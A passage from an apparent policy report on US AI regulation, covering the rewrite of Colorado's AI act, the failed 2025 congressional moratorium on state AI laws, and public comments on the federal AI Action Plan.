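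On Sunday, August 24, consumer groups, unions, educators and some businesses reached a tentative deal. That night Rodriguez proposed joint and several liability, under which someone harmed by a discriminatory system could recover the full damages from either its developer or its deployer. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reported that no other state had such a rule for AI and that technology companies warned it would drive development out of Colorado. The deal had collapsed by Monday. Rodriguez removed nearly everything from SB 4 except a new start date, and Titone took her name off the bill.

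The short session partly explains this result. With months to talk, the two sides might have traded a narrower liability rule for stronger disclosures. They could not do that in a few hours, but a majority could agree to change a date because that required no decision about liability. A delay is therefore likely whenever negotiators run out of time, and it suits the side that would rather the law never took effect. Time pressure also helped somewhat. Senator Jeff Bridges said he had seen more progress in two and a half days of talks than in the previous two and a half years.

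The fight also took up time in a session that the governor had called to address the budget. Rodriguez had expected the session to last about three days, but it lasted six. The Colorado Sun (2025) wrote that it could not end until legislators resolved the AI question. Tax disputes may also have lengthened it.

### What the 2026 law keeps and drops

The new date fell after the 2026 session instead of near its start, so legislators had a full session to act, but they did most of the negotiating outside it. Polis set up a working group in October 2025, and by March 2026 it had a proposed framework, which Mayer Brown (2026) described as dropping several of the original law's duties. Rodriguez, in his last year in office because of term limits, introduced SB 26-189 on May 1.

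The formal steps were still rushed. Legislative analysts marked their cost estimate for the bill as preliminary "due to time constraints." But little opposition remained. At the hearing on May 5, the technology association and the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado supported the bill. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), the state Chamber of Commerce, a communications workers' local and Consumer Reports wanted amendments, and nobody testified against it. Titone and the senator who had proposed full repeal in August became cosponsors. Polis signed the bill on May 14.

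| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | None; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk-management programs, impact assessments and yearly reviews | Deployers | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Technical documentation for deployers | Yes | Yes, including notice of important updates |
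| Telling people that an automated system is in use | Yes | Yes; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Rights after an unfavorable decision | Correct wrong data; appeal to a human if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days; correct wrong data; human review if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation until 2030 |

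People who lose a job or a loan keep most of the individual rights in the original act, but companies no longer have to check beforehand whether their systems discriminate. Those checks matter because a single rejected applicant can rarely tell from an explanation that a system is rejecting a whole group too often.

The new act also settles the liability dispute from August. In a discrimination lawsuit, a court divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to fault, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), the text signed into law, also voids contracts that would shift that liability to the other party. It exempts much of health care, but not decisions about employment.

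By then the June 30 deadline mattered less. On April 27, a federal court hearing a lawsuit by the AI company xAI had granted a joint request from xAI and the state to bar Colorado from enforcing the 2024 act. The order also covered any replacement passed that session, according to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026). Legislators therefore replaced a law that the attorney general could not have enforced on June 30, which suggests that the working group's agreement had become at least as important as the deadline.

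Vivek (2026) reports in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* that, in the same session as the rewrite, the legislature also passed laws on children's use of chatbots, AI in psychotherapy and health insurers' use of AI. This is some evidence that the rewrite didn't crowd out other AI bills in 2026, but it doesn't show what Rodriguez and the working group would otherwise have done with their time.

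The same groups must argue their case again before an agency, because the attorney general has to write rules on explanations and human review by January 1, 2027. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy under which federal law might preempt even the reduced version. The law is now harder to postpone, however, because it takes effect before the next regular session opens and another delay would require a special session.

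### Repair or delay

Polis and business groups said the 2024 law was unworkable, and they had some support from people with no obvious interest in weakening it. School board and school executive associations said their members could not afford to comply by February 2026, and state agencies could not agree on what the law covered. The governor, the attorney general and several Democratic members of Congress all wanted more time. The civil-liberties and disability groups that supported the 2026 bill evidently thought it was worth passing, although they may have feared something worse if it failed.

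Consumer advocates and unions saw delay as the industry's strategy. Titone told colleagues in August that technology companies "do not want compromise, they do not want any liability." This view has some support, since the technology association opposed a bill in May 2025 that removed the duty of care but kept impact assessments, then supported one a year later that removed both. Industry had gained from waiting, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) noted that the rewrite repealed significant parts of the law as well as delaying it again.

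Simon had concluded from the August result that the law was hard to undo, because after so much lobbying its opponents had won only a few months' delay and no change to its substance. Nine months later the legislature replaced it. The postponement was worth more than it first appeared, because it gave opponents a whole session to negotiate from a starting point less favorable to the law.

The fact that companies gained from delay does not prove that they planned it. Forseth, who thought industry had been offered nearly everything, also said that technology companies could not agree on how the state should regulate them. A divided industry might reject every specific text and ask for more time without having a strategy. The technology association's support for the 2026 bill also suggests that it would not resist every binding rule, although that bill came with another postponement.

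In each round, the law's supporters had to do more work and kept less of the law. Rodriguez sponsored the original bill and all three bills in the table. Unions and consumer groups testified or bargained in 2024, in both sessions of 2025 and again in 2026. Business groups had to return too, but they could treat a postponement as a partial success, while for supporters it was a loss even when the text survived.

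The 2024 law never took effect, so the claim that it was unworkable remains untested. A year of enforcement would have provided information missing from the votes, testimony and lobbying records, including how many systems the law covered, what an impact assessment cost a small company, and whether the assessments found any discrimination.

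## The 2025 attempts to block state AI laws through the budget and defense bills

Four days after Colorado's legislature adjourned in May 2025 without changing its AI law, Republicans in the US House of Representatives proposed a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of such laws in every state. The moratorium was an unusual form of preemption because it would not have replaced state rules with federal ones. Its supporters put it in that year's budget bill, but the Senate removed it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. A second attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed in early December.

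### Why attach a proposal to a larger bill

Attaching a proposal to a larger bill saves floor time and can spare the proposal a separate vote. Members who object to it often have to vote against the whole bill, and few will give up a tax cut or a military pay raise to do that. Both benefits are greatest when members hardly notice the proposal.

The 2025 budget bill, which President Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill, also appealed to supporters of preemption because it could pass the Senate with a simple majority. Congress considered it under reconciliation, a fast procedure for bills that change federal spending, revenue or the debt limit. The Senate may debate such a bill for only 20 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process*, so nobody needs 60 votes to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats, so an ordinary preemption bill would have needed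 votes from at least seven Democrats.

In exchange, everything in the bill must satisfy the Byrd rule, which keeps unrelated policy out of reconciliation. A provision breaks the rule if, for example, it doesn't change spending or revenue, or its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other purposes. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, reviews the text with senators' staff beforehand in a process called the "Byrd bath." Waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

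The annual defense bill, formally the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), sets military policy and authorizes defense spending. Congress had enacted one for 64 fiscal years in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and members often attach legislation from other committees to it. The Byrd rule doesn't apply to it, but the usual 60-vote threshold does.

### How the House passed the moratorium

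The idea came from a May 2024 blog post by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who proposed a "learning period moratorium", according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz requested some form of preemption. Google wanted it paired with a national framework, and OpenAI wanted a voluntary framework. A tech lobbyist told Obsolete that a ban with no framework was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies also wanted one but feared looking greedy.

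Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text on Sunday, May 11. It barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems," as quoted in IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. The markup began two days later and lasted 26 hours. The same text contained the largest Medicaid cuts in history, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, so the moratorium competed with them for members' attention. An amendment to remove the moratorium failed.

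Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried to tie the moratorium to the budget. He told the committee that it would "safeguard" the $500 million that the bill gave the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems with AI, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214, after adding an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties.

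On June 3, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. MeriTalk quotes her as saying she thought she was voting on "taxes, energy, and border security." The bill ran to about 940 pages, and Greene complained that members receive the full text very late. The bill passed by one vote, so her opposition would have been enough to defeat it, although party leaders would have pressed her hard and might have changed her mind or someone else's. Greene also had a reason to say she hadn't known about the clause once it became unpopular. Even so, legislators rarely say so plainly that they voted for a provision because they hadn't noticed it.

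### The Senate turns a ban into a condition on broadband money

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had to get the moratorium past the Byrd rule. His June 5 text made the moratorium a condition for states to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which funds internet access in poorly served areas. BEAD already had $42.45 billion, and Cruz's revised proposal added $500 million. Many insiders, including Vice President JD Vance, expected the Senate parliamentarian to reject the provision. She approved it on June 21, which shocked even Jason Van Beek, who had spent two decades as a senior Senate aide.

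Cruz said only the new $500 million was at stake. Bullock and Arnold, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, read the text differently in *The AI Moratorium* (2025). One subsection applied the condition only to new money, but another let the Commerce Department take back grants from any state that broke it, without distinguishing between new grants and old ones. A state that accepted a small share of the $500 million and later enforced an AI law, even by mistake, could therefore have lost its share of the whole program.

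The parliamentarian then reopened her review. On June 27, Senate Democrats announced that she would allow the provision only if its conditions applied solely to the new money, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Three days later, Cruz's office was still telling Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, that she was wrong about the older grants, but Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* reported that states accepting new money could still lose those grants.

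| Date in 2025 | Version | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| May 11 | House committee | Ten years, all states |
| May 22 | House | Ten years, all states; exempts criminal penalties |
| June 5 | Senate | Ten years; tied to broadband funding |
| June 27 | Senate, after the second review | Ten years; conditions limited to the new $500 million |
| June 29 | Cruz–Blackburn compromise | Five years; some exemptions, including for child safety and people's likenesses |
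| July 1 | Senate | Removed |

Fitting the moratorium into a budget bill also made it less useful to the companies that wanted it. A state that turned down the new money could probably have kept its AI laws, and California had little reason to give up its authority for a share of $500 million. Obsolete pointed out that rural Republican states had more reason to accept. Montana and New York expected similar amounts from the broadband program as a whole, but the money equaled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's. The Senate version would therefore have put the most pressure on states that were less likely to regulate AI.

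### How opponents drew attention to it

State officials were the first large group to object, because many of them had passed the laws in question. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, asked Congress in early June to remove the provision. Forty attorneys general opposed it, as did 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, heard about it after her legislature had finished a session in which it passed AI protections for children. She told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Texas legislators would not hold another regular session for two years, so they could not have replaced a law that Congress blocked.

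The parents' and consumer groups Moms Against Media Addiction, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen had collected more than 60,000 signatures on a petition against the moratorium by June 23, according to Axios (2025). CalMatters (2025) reported that the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed it. American Edge, an advocacy group that Meta funds, said it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting the moratorium.

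The warning about $42 billion got attention that arguments about AI could not, because every senator could see that a program already paying for internet connections in their home state might lose its money. It also gave people who cared about rural broadband a reason to read an AI clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was among those spreading it. Cruz had added the broadband money to satisfy a procedural rule, but it gave his opponents their best way of getting noticed. Axios later concluded that tying the moratorium to broadband had "backfired," partly because the warnings brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian.

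The moratorium skipped the committee stage in the Senate because it was part of the budget bill, and Cantwell tried to restore that stage. On June 11 she and other Democrats asked for a markup of the Commerce Committee's part of the bill. A week later she held an online discussion with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and the attorneys general of their states, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

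Severe risks from advanced AI played little part in the public argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about those risks, wrote in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025) that almost nobody had mentioned them aloud. Opponents of the moratorium talked about children, artists, privacy and big technology companies. But the moratorium would have blocked frontier AI laws too, such as SB 53, which California was still considering. Attention to children's safety therefore helped protect the states' power to regulate catastrophic risk. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the crowding-out claim were true.

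### June 29 to July 1: the compromise and the vote

Blackburn, who had been the most prominent Republican critic of the moratorium, reached a deal with Cruz on Sunday, June 29. The deal cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. But exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) explains that critics called this test vague and likely to produce lawsuits. Public Citizen said on Monday that the new language "fixes nothing."

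The conservative lawyer Mike Davis called the podcaster Steve Bannon at 8 a.m. that Monday and asked for the first hour of Bannon's show, *War Room*. Bannon told Nguyen for *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that this was a lot to ask, because the show existed to push Republicans into line and the budget bill contained many other things to push for. A populist campaign also has to choose which issues get its audience's attention. Davis, who called the provision "AI amnesty," said that 3,000 people contacted their senators' offices a total of 9,000 times. He also urged the White House to keep Trump from endorsing the compromise.

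Blackburn withdrew from the deal that evening and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision, and Bannon took credit. Van Beek, by then a lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute, told Nguyen that events "basically went down the way" Bannon and Davis described, but Blackburn's spokesperson disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. Other groups were also warning that Tennessee would lose its protections for children and artists under the deal, so nobody can say how much the calls influenced her decision.

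Reconciliation, which was supposed to spare the moratorium a separate vote, now gave its opponents a way to force one. Once debate time on a reconciliation bill runs out, senators may keep offering amendments in what they call a "vote-a-rama," usually with two minutes of explanation before each vote. After a seven-week campaign that drew in 17 governors and 40 attorneys general, the provision got 20 minutes of floor time. According to the Senate Press Gallery (2025), Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m. on Tuesday, voting opened at 4:09, and the result came at 4:24. The Senate had just voted on dental coverage in Medicare and went straight on to wind and solar power.

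The 99–1 result exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the idea. Shortly before the vote, the likely majority for removal was the 47 Democrats and four Republicans (Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Susan Collins). Cruz then voted to delete his own provision, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. Neil Chilson, who had campaigned for the moratorium, said the lopsided vote was a way to save face, and Mowshowitz found this credible. Nicole Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, wrote in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025) that it failed because of how Cruz drafted it to fit reconciliation, not because of nearly unanimous opposition to such bans.

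The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day by 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie. Greene had promised to vote against the bill if it came back to the House with the moratorium. A bill that can lose so few votes is a poor place for a controversial clause, because its leaders have good reason to drop anything that could lose them one.

### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption had a serious argument, though the moratorium was a crude way to act on it. A frontier model is the same product in every state. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that Sam Altman told Cruz in May it was hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of rules. If a company follows the strictest state's rules everywhere, that state's legislators in effect govern people who cannot vote for them. Daniel Castro of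 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, told StateScoop, in *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*, that conflicting rules would put American companies at a disadvantage against China, which pursues a coordinated national strategy. By July 2025 nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and legislators had proposed nearly 1,000 more, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

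Some critics of the moratorium accepted part of the case for national rules. Charlie Bullock, in *AI Federalism* (2025), wrote that the federal government would ideally take the lead on frontier AI development, and that early state rules might lock in a bad approach. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, find that national rules work best where one large product serves the whole country. Food labels are one of their examples. In the late 1980s, manufacturers who feared having to follow many different state labeling laws lobbied for federal ones, and Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change.

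The moratorium was much broader than this argument can justify. It covered not only frontier models but also software that evaluates mortgage applications, and states have long regulated many uses of that kind. It also came before state laws conflicted much. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, mostly narrow ones on subjects such as fake sexual images and political advertising. When Obsolete's reporter asked for state laws with incompatible requirements, Chilson pointed to 57 definitions of AI. Sorting through those definitions costs money, especially for small companies, but Congress could fix that by adopting a common definition.

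Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the bill would create "a single national standard," but it contained no standard. Supporters replied that a pause would give Congress time to write one. The pause might well have made writing one a lower priority for Congress. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress is most likely to regulate a new technology when companies fear many state laws more than one federal law. A ten-year ban on state enforcement would have removed that fear and much of the industry's reason to ask for a federal bill. Obernolte himself had said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing." Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group that opposed the moratorium, said some preemption might have had a role alongside a substantive federal standard.

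### The defense bill and the executive order

Guthrie said after the July vote that he would keep working for preemption. On November 17, news outlets reported that House Republican leaders were considering putting preemption in the defense bill, and Trump called for action against state "overregulation" the next day. Bullock wrote that nobody had published the text of the proposal as of November 24.

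The Byrd rule did not apply to the defense bill, so supporters no longer needed to tie the ban to broadband money, but they did need Democratic votes in the Senate, which the budget bill had not required. Senior members of the two armed services committees usually negotiate the final defense bill, and both chambers then tend to vote on it without amendments. Opponents therefore had to keep the ban out of the negotiated text, because they might not have been able to remove it on the floor as they had with the budget bill.

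The opponents succeeded in about two weeks. In early December, House majority leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the same alliance as in the summer, which included child-safety groups, Bannon, AI safety advocates and Senator Bernie Sanders. It also argues that the industry lost five months and a good deal of political capital by asking twice for preemption without a meaningful federal standard. Toward the end, Nathan Leamer, who ran an industry-funded group, endorsed a broader framework than such groups would have accepted six months earlier.

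Trump then acted without Congress by signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. He directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force that would challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some of their remaining broadband money. Federal agencies also had to look for other grants to which they could attach similar conditions.

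An executive order needs no floor time or votes, so opponents could not defeat it by calling senators. But it cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade judges, and states can sue if an agency adds conditions that Congress did not authorize. The order also asked White House advisers to draft a federal preemption law, which led to some of the competing proposals of 2026. It said the draft should not override state laws on child safety. That exemption would have removed one of the main reasons parents' groups had joined the earlier fights, although Trump may have included it simply because he agreed with them.

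### Whether the fight cost safety groups their own bills

Van Beek gave the most direct statement from a safety group. He told Obsolete that he had doubted preemption could survive the Byrd rule, that its progress caught him and others "off guard," and that he hadn't expected to be "having to fight this battle this early in the game." His remarks show that the fight upset the Future of Life Institute's plans, but he didn't identify any work the institute gave up. Other safety advocates who spoke about the fight, including Chris MacKenzie of ARI and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, described a victory and didn't mention any bill they had put aside.

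The two attempts still probably diverted some effort from other work. Together they took about nine weeks of 2025, which a small organization's lobbyists could have spent seeking support for federal testing or incident-reporting rules. However, Republican leaders were busy with the budget in June and the defense bill in November, and no frontier safety bill was close to a vote in Congress, so the groups probably lost preparation time more than a chance to pass a law. Work on state bills also continued, with New York's legislature passing the RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill, during the June fight and Scott Wiener adding the main transparency requirements to SB 53 in July.

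The moratorium fight may even have helped New York's RAISE Act. National Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and the RAISE Act's supporters feared that New York's two US senators would oppose their bill too. An anonymous consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that neither senator had taken a position even in private, because the moratorium had made it politically toxic for a Democrat to oppose state AI rules. This is one person's explanation, and that person was on the winning side, but it suggests that the fight gave safety groups a benefit they could hardly have gained from the same weeks of ordinary lobbying.

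The alliance also lasted. In May 2026, more than 60 Trump supporters asked the president to test and approve the most powerful AI models before their release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The signers included Bannon and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which focuses partly on existential risks. Testing before release is much closer to the safety campaign's agenda than defending state laws on deepfakes. But Steinhauser was already a conservative campaign strategist, so he and the other signers might have found one another without the moratorium.

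Signing a letter is also far easier than passing a bill. Mowshowitz noted that blocking the moratorium required only a few Republican defectors, who could each object for a different reason. Passing a law, he noted, needs a different coalition. Evangelicals, unions and AI safety researchers would all have to accept the same text. They would also have to keep defending state laws in the meantime, since preemption defeated in one bill can be added to the next. Woolf reports that Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and others pledged $200 million to new super PACs in August 2025. The groups that won in July therefore soon had to respond to an expensive election campaign as well.

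The larger effect of these attempts may have been to change what Congress was willing to discuss. Bullock argued in November that another moratorium would probably need to include substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance, since supporters would have to win over Democratic senators. He still thought the most likely outcome was that nothing would pass. But companies that wanted relief from state laws now had a reason to use their own time and influence to push for a federal bill, which the safety campaign had been unable to get onto the decision agenda by itself.

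## Federal agencies: public comments and executive action on AI

In December 2025, President Trump used an executive order to try to limit state AI laws, which Congress had twice declined to do. Agencies are also short of time and staff, and unlike legislators, they must address public comments when they write binding rules.

### When an agency has to answer

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a binding rule generally publishes a proposed text, invites anyone to comment in writing, considers the comments, and then issues a final rule with an explanation. Courts expect the explanation to answer the significant comments, roughly those that would justify changing the rule if they were right, and can strike down the rule if the agency ignored one. A committee chair who is short of time can leave a bill alone, but an agency that wants to finish a rule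 has to spend staff time on every serious objection, even if the objection changes nobody's mind.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that the federal government took three years to change one number, the national air pollution standard for fine particles. Officials processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, although the statute requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. Agencies can still choose which rules to start, and in doing so they ration attention much as a committee chair does.

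Officials issue a request for information to collect ideas, often before they have drafted anything. They don't have to respond to the comments, and they can decide how closely to read them. They also choose the question. In late September, for example, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) asked which regulations the government should reform "to promote AI innovation and adoption." People who wanted a new rule could also comment, but OSTP had not asked for new rules.

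### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

OSTP had already used a request for information to prepare the administration's main AI strategy. On January 23, 2025, Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The request went out on February 6, and the comment period closed on March 15. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions.

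Individuals sent 9,313 of the responses, and about 95 percent of those concerned AI and copyright, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. More than 90 percent of the individual comments were very short and had little substance. IFP focused on 721 submissions from organizations and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them. Of these, 1,129 concerned infrastructure such as power and data centers, 605 evidence of AI's risks, and 194 export controls. A recommendation could count under several topics.

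One person spending ten minutes on each of the 10,068 responses would need about 42 working weeks to read them all. OSTP published the plan on July 23, 130 days after the comment period ended. It did not have to reply to the responses, so it could skim them.

The large AI companies mostly wanted faster construction and fewer state rules. OpenAI proposed protecting companies from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily let the federal government review their models. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said avoiding "the state stuff" should be part of the incentive (Insurance Journal, 2025).

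Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the submissions closely and found that hardly any company argued for safety measures, with Anthropic a notable exception. Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and to require developers to test their models for critical national-security risks if evidence of such risks emerged. It also asked for tighter export controls and, according to Just Security, 50 more gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. Anthropic was thus competing for officials' attention on several issues at once, and this administration could grant some of its requests much more easily than others.

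Other organizations made requests closer to the safety campaign's agenda. IFP found groups of recommendations for an incident-reporting system and for mandatory testing by developers or outside auditors. Civil-rights and civil-liberties groups had different priorities. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted enforceable audits for bias, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted government agencies to invite public comment before adopting AI tools.

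### How far the plan followed the comments

The finished plan was 28 pages long and had no legal force of its own. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with comments from 755 organizations. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper by Dinesh from Georgetown University, compared it with comments from seven AI companies. The table combines their findings with the requests that Carvão and colleagues describe.

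| Request | Who asked | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centers and energy | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Adopted, with some of the companies' specific proposals |
| Support for open models | Meta, IBM and others | Adopted |
| Federal ability to evaluate powerful models | Amazon, Anthropic | Adopted, without requiring developers to test |
| Preemption of state AI laws | Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Told agencies to consider limiting funds to states whose AI rules might undermine the funding |
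| Looser export controls | Google, Meta, OpenAI | Rejected in favor of stronger enforcement |
| Copyright protection for creators | Nearly all individuals, many organizations | Nothing |
| A federal privacy law; guardrails for high-risk uses | Many organizations | Nothing substantial |

Roughly 8,800 individuals wrote about copyright, but the plan did not mention it. AI companies wanted the government to say that training a model on copyrighted work is "fair use," and Georgetown Law called the omission a "surprising snub" to them. Trump was friendlier to the companies in his speech launching the plan, arguing against letting copyright enforcement hold back AI. He also called for a single federal standard in place of 50 state ones, according to Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025).

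The AI Now Institute joined more than 90 other groups in launching a rival "People's AI Action Plan" and described the official plan as "written by Big Tech interests." The critics said this shortly before the White House published the official plan, so they were judging the administration's general direction.

In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) offer more systematic support for the critics. They compared the letters with the plan using topic modeling, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effects on life, and other groups wrote more about its development. The plan's topics were closest to the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

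Topic modeling detects subjects but reveals little about positions. A company's request for weaker export controls and a plan for stronger ones would look similar because both are about export controls. Dinesh avoids this problem by comparing specific requests. For instance, Meta asked for a nationwide permit for data centers under the Clean Water Act, and the plan proposed exploring one. A detail like that is much less likely to match by chance.

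Dinesh argues that the similarities cannot be coincidental, because agencies have to consider the comments they receive. Agencies have that duty in rulemaking, but it did not apply here. Dinesh also infers that Meta heavily influenced the support for open models, because no other top AI company discussed the issue. But IBM, which Dinesh did not include, argued for open models at length, and IFP counted 156 recommendations on open-source AI.

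The timing also makes influence hard to establish. Trump's January order set the goals of AI dominance and fewer burdens on companies before anybody commented, so companies could read it and ask for things the White House already wanted. Almost any plan would also have matched many of the 4,784 recommendations. Neither study has better evidence, such as an early draft that changed after a particular comment arrived or an official's account of where an idea came from. The rejected requests on export controls do show that the companies could not get everything they wanted.

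### The evidence that commenters supply

A comment that doesn't change a policy can still supply facts that officials lack. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined who provides such evidence. They gathered 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets, the public files for proposed rules and requests for information. They excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, along with form letters and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664.

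Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract each citation and checked the results against hand-marked documents. The model found 81 to 90 percent of the citations, depending on their format, and about a fifth of what it returned was wrong. They then compared commenters, adjusting for comment length and for differences between organizations and dockets.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of equal length | Approximate number in a comment of typical length |
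|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. About 42 percent of research citations were to preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. More than half of the commenters cited their own organization's work at least once, but 38 of the 779 accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations. Those 38 included civil society groups and universities as well as companies.

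Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through superior information. Their data show that companies cite less, but companies don't necessarily have less information. A developer describing how its own unreleased model behaves has nothing to cite, and officials may have no other source for that knowledge. Companies may also put evidence in attachments, which the study left out. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used citations or whether regulators paid attention to them.

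The study also tests only part of the theory it discusses. In a 2010 article, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that well-resourced groups can gain control of a rulemaking by supplying too much information, which she called "information capture." Because an agency must answer significant comments, a company has good reason to raise every technical point it can. Agency staff spend their time on those points, and groups with few experts struggle to follow the argument. A lobby group in Wagner's account gains by making an issue harder to decide, whereas in Cotton and Dellis's model of the bridge and the arena it gains by making one easier. The study compares comments of equal length, which removes much of the volume that Wagner was worried about.

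### Why influence on rules is hard to see

Studies of federal rulemaking disagree about business influence. Tran and colleagues report that the first ones, from around 1998 to 2002, found little sign of it. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues later found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Respondents to a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Mass campaigns of near-identical letters seem to have little measurable effect.

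Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules found that when agencies cited a public comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text about two thirds of the time. They often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks agencies do this to protect themselves in court. A well-resourced group may therefore get a careful answer, and take up a good deal of staff time, without changing the rule.

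Changes between the proposed and final rule can also be misleading, as a model by Groll and O'Halloran shows. In the model, an industry wants no regulation and an agency prefers some. The agency proposes a rule, and the industry lobbies to weaken it through comments, pressure on officials or threats to sue. The more the industry lobbies, the more it costs the industry, and lobbying may also burden the agency. The agency anticipates all this when it writes its proposal.

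Suppose the agency wants a rule of strength 10, and each unit of lobbying weakens it by 1. If *e* units cost the industry *e*², and each unit imposes a burden *b* on the agency, the final strength is 10 − *b*/2, or zero if that is negative.

| Burden on the agency per unit of lobbying | Proposed strength | Final strength | Visible weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
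| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

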